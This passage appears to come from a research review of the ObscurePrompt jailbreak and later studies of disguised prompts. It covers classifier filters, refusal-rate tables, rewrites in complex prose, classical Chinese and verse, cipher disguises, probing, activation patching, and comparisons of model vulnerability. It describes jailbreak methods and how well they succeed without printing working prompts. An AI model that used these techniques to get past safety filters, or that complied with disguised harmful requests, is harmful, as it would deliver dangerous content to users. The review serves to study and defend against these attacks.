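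An operator can also use a separate classifier to screen prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. OpenAI provides its moderation classifier for this purpose, and developers can run Llama Guard themselves.

Disguised prompts can fool input classifiers as well as the models they protect. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), Llama Guard caught 81.64% of plain unsafe prompts but only 57.48% of jailbreak prompts. A system that deciphers the text before classifying it caught 94.05%. *DoubtProbe* (2026) argues that classifiers are vulnerable because they have to interpret the prompt, and many attacks are designed to manipulate that interpretation. An obscure prompt might therefore get past both the classifier and the model for the same reason.

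A filter on the output avoids part of this problem. When Cao and colleagues used Llama Guard to screen the answers of Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 57% to 25%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%. The filter was much weaker against PAIR, which still drew unsafe answers 49% of the time. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) comes closest to testing a defense against obscure wording. In that test, filtering both input and output, with translation added to the output check, reduced the success of an obscure-language attack but did not stop it.

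## What later research showed about obscure wording, 2025 to 2026

### ObscurePrompt in TrustGen

Yue Huang, first author of the ObscurePrompt study, later led TrustGen, a benchmark that tests generative models for safety, truthfulness, fairness and other qualities. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it to test language models against 15 kinds of jailbreak, including ObscurePrompt.

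A web-browsing agent collected examples for the unsafe topics in SORRY-Bench. Language models then used the examples to write harmful requests and adapted them to each attack. The reported percentages are consistent with 40 prompts per attack for each model, so each prompt would account for 2.5 percentage points. The researchers used a version of Llama Guard to judge the answers, whereas the 2024 study used keyword matching. They reported refusal rates, so a low figure means the attack often worked. The table shows the percentages for ten of the 16 models with detailed results.

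| Model | Average refusal rate, 15 attacks | Refusal rate, ObscurePrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.00 | 100.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.17 | 97.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.67 | 100.00 |
| GPT-4o | 87.17 | 80.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.33 | 45.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.33 | 77.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.67 | 32.50 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 59.83 | 40.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 74.67 | 57.50 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 72.00 | 50.00 |

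The Claude and Gemini series and OpenAI's o1 models refused more than 90% of all prompts, and the Claude and Gemini models refused nearly every ObscurePrompt prompt. Most open models refused far less often. Huang, Gao and colleagues suggest that external filters may have blocked some prompts to the proprietary models, in which case the gap is not due to safety training alone.

The study names ObscurePrompt and fictional scenarios as the attacks that considerably lowered refusal rates. Averaged over the 16 models, the refusal rate was about 70% for ObscurePrompt and 43% for fictional scenarios. Role-playing, at 68%, was slightly more effective than ObscurePrompt. Two attacks that only gave instructions about the form of the answer were much less effective, with refusal rates of about 90%.

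ObscurePrompt normally combines obscure wording with techniques like these. In TrustGen's tests, it did better than the instructions about form but no better than role-playing alone. If TrustGen's version also combined obscure wording with such techniques, these results don't show that the obscurity added anything. It is unclear which techniques the prompts contained, because the TrustGen paper leaves ObscurePrompt out of its list of attack methods.

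In TrustGen, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 13 of 40 ObscurePrompt prompts, while the 8-billion-parameter model refused 31. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and it reverses a pattern from 2024, when Huang and colleagues found that larger Llama models resisted the attack better. It fits the theory that more capable models are easier to jailbreak with unfamiliar text. But the larger Mixtral model refused more often than the smaller one, and GPT-4o refused about as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini.

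### Complex wording, classical Chinese and verse

Later attacks changed the style of requests in other ways. *InfoFlood* (2025) rewrites requests in excessively complex language and reports that this works without an added prefix or suffix. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) puts requests into classical Chinese, a terse literary language that differs greatly from modern Chinese. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) turns requests into verse and reports that models complied far more often than with the same requests in prose.

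All three share ObscurePrompt's basic idea of keeping a request's meaning while making its language less ordinary. *InfoFlood* provides the most direct evidence on whether wording alone can jailbreak a model, which the 2024 study did not measure. Its result suggests that it can for some models. However, a long and complex rewrite can also add context that makes the request look legitimate, which would be a different cause from unfamiliar style.

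The poetry study includes a plain-language comparison, which the ObscurePrompt study lacks. The comparison shows that style can matter a great deal, but verse also suggests fiction and figurative meaning, which obscure prose doesn't necessarily do.

### A controlled test of the general theory

Most jailbreak studies measure only whether a model refuses, but mismatched generalization also implies that the model keeps its abilities. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and abilities on the same disguised text.

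They disguised text by fixed rules, mainly by replacing each letter with another. If T is the rule and x the original text, a reverse rule recovers it exactly: T⁻¹(T(x)) = x. The disguise therefore loses no information. For each model, they compared two changes:

change in ability = U_t − U_o

change in harmful answers = A_t − A_o

Here U is the score on ordinary tasks, A is the percentage of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, and the subscripts stand for original and transformed text. If abilities and refusals both carried over to the transformed text, U and A would change little.

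Models usually need some preparation to read the disguised text. Without it, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every ability test written in disguised text and gave no harmful answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on disguised examples. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, they put examples in the prompt instead.

The researchers measured ability with 100 questions each from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, ARC-Challenge, a science test, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They tested for harmful answers with 100 AdvBench requests. Two language models rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as harmful only if both rated it at least 3. In a check of 100 GPT-4.1 mini answers, this method agreed with a human annotator 96% of the time.

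After preparation, GPT-4.1 mini gave harmful answers to 13.3% of ordinary requests and 74.3% of disguised ones. Its MMLU score was 9.7 points lower on disguised text, but its other two scores were slightly higher. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 2.3% of ordinary requests and 43.0% of disguised ones, and none of its ability scores fell by more than 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12.0%.

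Answering an exam question differs from answering an open-ended harmful request, so the two changes might not be comparable. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each AdvBench request, with the same subject area, structure and approximate length. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that the models fulfilled and the percentage of harmful requests that they answered harmfully.

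| Model | Harmless, ordinary text | Harmless, disguised | Harmful, ordinary text | Harmful, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 89.3 | 85.0 | 18.7 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 83.7 | 3.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0 | 98.3 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

The disguise barely affected harmless requests, but harmful answers rose by 51 to 64 points. This is much better evidence for the theory than an attack success rate alone, because it shows that the models still understood what they read.

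These figures overstate the effect of the disguise itself, because a tenth of the examples used to prepare the models showed compliance with disguised harmful requests and so partly taught the models to comply. When every example was harmless, Llama3-8B's rate still rose from 1.7% to 40.3%, but Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 1% to 11%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 28%, more than it had with harmful examples present. Perhaps the harmful examples made Claude more likely to treat disguised requests as harmful, but the study does not test this.

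In another experiment, researchers added examples of refusals to Llama3-8B's training data, once in plain text and once in disguised text. The plain examples barely changed the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests, which stood at 38.3%. The same examples in disguised text cut the rate to 8.3%, with no loss of ability.

Having the model restore the plain text first also helped, lowering Llama3-8B's rate from 40.3% to 14.3% in the version prepared only on harmless examples. This step resembles the paraphrase defense against ObscurePrompt. Here it must have worked by removing the disguise, because the requests contained no jailbreak techniques for it to damage.

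The effect extends to larger models and to behaviors other than refusal. Harmful answers rose from 2% to 63% in Llama3-70B. On disguised text, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3 Flash agreed more often with a user's stated opinion and chose more stereotyped answers. In a test with three-turn conversations, however, the gap for Llama3-8B was under three points when its preparation had been harmless.

Some newer commercial models resisted disguised harmful requests. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of them, and in 70% of cases it dropped the disguise and refused in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned an empty refusal to prompts in this format. Li and colleagues attribute the Claude refusals to changes in the provider's filters. If so, the models themselves might still be vulnerable.

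### What happened inside the model

Li and colleagues also examined how Llama3-8B represents harmful requests. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones using these activations. They measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

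In layers 16 to 20, the probes reached about 99% on plain text but only about 80% on disguised text. In the first eight layers, they did no better than guessing on disguised text. The model still represented the disguised requests as harmful, but in later layers and less distinctly.

The researchers tested whether this difference affected the answers by using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They inserted activations from the plain version of each harmful request while the model was answering the disguised version. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model prepared on harmless examples, and from 68% to 8% in the one prepared on both harmless and harmful examples.

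The result is good evidence that disguising a request weakens the processing that normally leads to a refusal. It is less clear that a faint signal of harm is the whole cause, because the copied activations also contain other information about the plain request. Patching may have worked partly by restoring the original wording.

Huang and colleagues proposed something similar for obscure English, but requests that were obscured without jailbreak techniques still appeared among the harmful ones in their embedding plot. Obscure English may hide harm much less than a substituted alphabet does.

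The controlled study cannot settle that, because its definition of a disguise excludes ordinary changes of vocabulary, style and phrasing, which are what ObscurePrompt uses. Pretraining includes archaic, literary and technical English, so models can read it without preparation, and refusals learned in everyday English may carry over to it fairly well. The study strongly supports the general theory but leaves ObscurePrompt's version untested. The same design could be used to test obscure wording, with harmless and harmful requests in both plain and obscure English and refusal examples in one style or the other.

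### The effect on answer quality

A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal may still produce a poor answer, as Huang and colleagues warned about weaker models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They asked the models harmless biology questions with known answers, with and without the jailbreaks, and compared the scores.

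The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak, because a determined attacker would do the same. The figures are therefore closer to what a skilled attacker could get than to the result of a first attempt.

Much of the difference between models came from their ability to read the disguised questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. From Sonnet 4 onwards, jailbreaks that used no cipher reduced performance much less, usually by under 10%. One attack that left the question unchanged reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%.

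The losses were also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a test that mostly required recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%.

These results support the warning about weaker models. For the strongest models, however, a developer can't count on disguise to spoil the answer.

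The loss of quality from ObscurePrompt itself is harder to estimate, because none of the 28 jailbreaks used a language model to rewrite the request. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss grew with the amount of text a jailbreak added. Perplexity did not help explain the loss once they had allowed for length. This suggests that unusual wording need not reduce quality by itself, though most of the texts were ciphers rather than obscure prose.

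They also cite earlier research that found losses of over 90% for attacks such as PAIR, in which a language model rephrases the request. ObscurePrompt is more like these attacks than like a cipher. Rewriting can change or drop details of a request, and even a very capable target model cannot restore details missing from the prompt.

### Differences among recent models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of safety tests, including AdvBench, and 56 jailbreak techniques. They ranked the models by their worst result on each set under several further attacks, averaged across the five sets.

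The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which can reason at length before answering. The most vulnerable families were Seed-OSS, Mistral-v0.3 and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Release date predicted safety poorly. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2024.

Model size was also a poor guide to vulnerability. Larger models were more vulnerable in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families, among others, but less vulnerable in the Gemma family. Larger Llama models did better in the 2024 ObscurePrompt results, so that pattern is not a general rule.

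Later training can also undo earlier safety training. After Llama-3.1-70B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its rate of unsafe answers on AdvBench under one attack rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. A model's resistance to disguised requests therefore depends on any later training as well as on how varied the refusal examples were.

The commercial models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also differed in how well they resisted attack. All three gave unsafe answers to plain AdvBench requests less than 2% of the time. When an attack supplied the opening of the model's reply, the rate stayed at 0.19% for GPT-5.2 and reached 3.46% for Claude, but rose to 75.77% for Gemini. All three developers have since released newer models.

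The 56 techniques included SORRY-Bench's changes of dialect and style, but not ObscurePrompt. Role-playing, prompt injection and GCG's optimized strings worked best against recent models, so unusual style was not those models' main weakness. Techniques that disguised requests with Base64 still raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking to 4.4 times its usual level, even though that model ranked second for safety overall.
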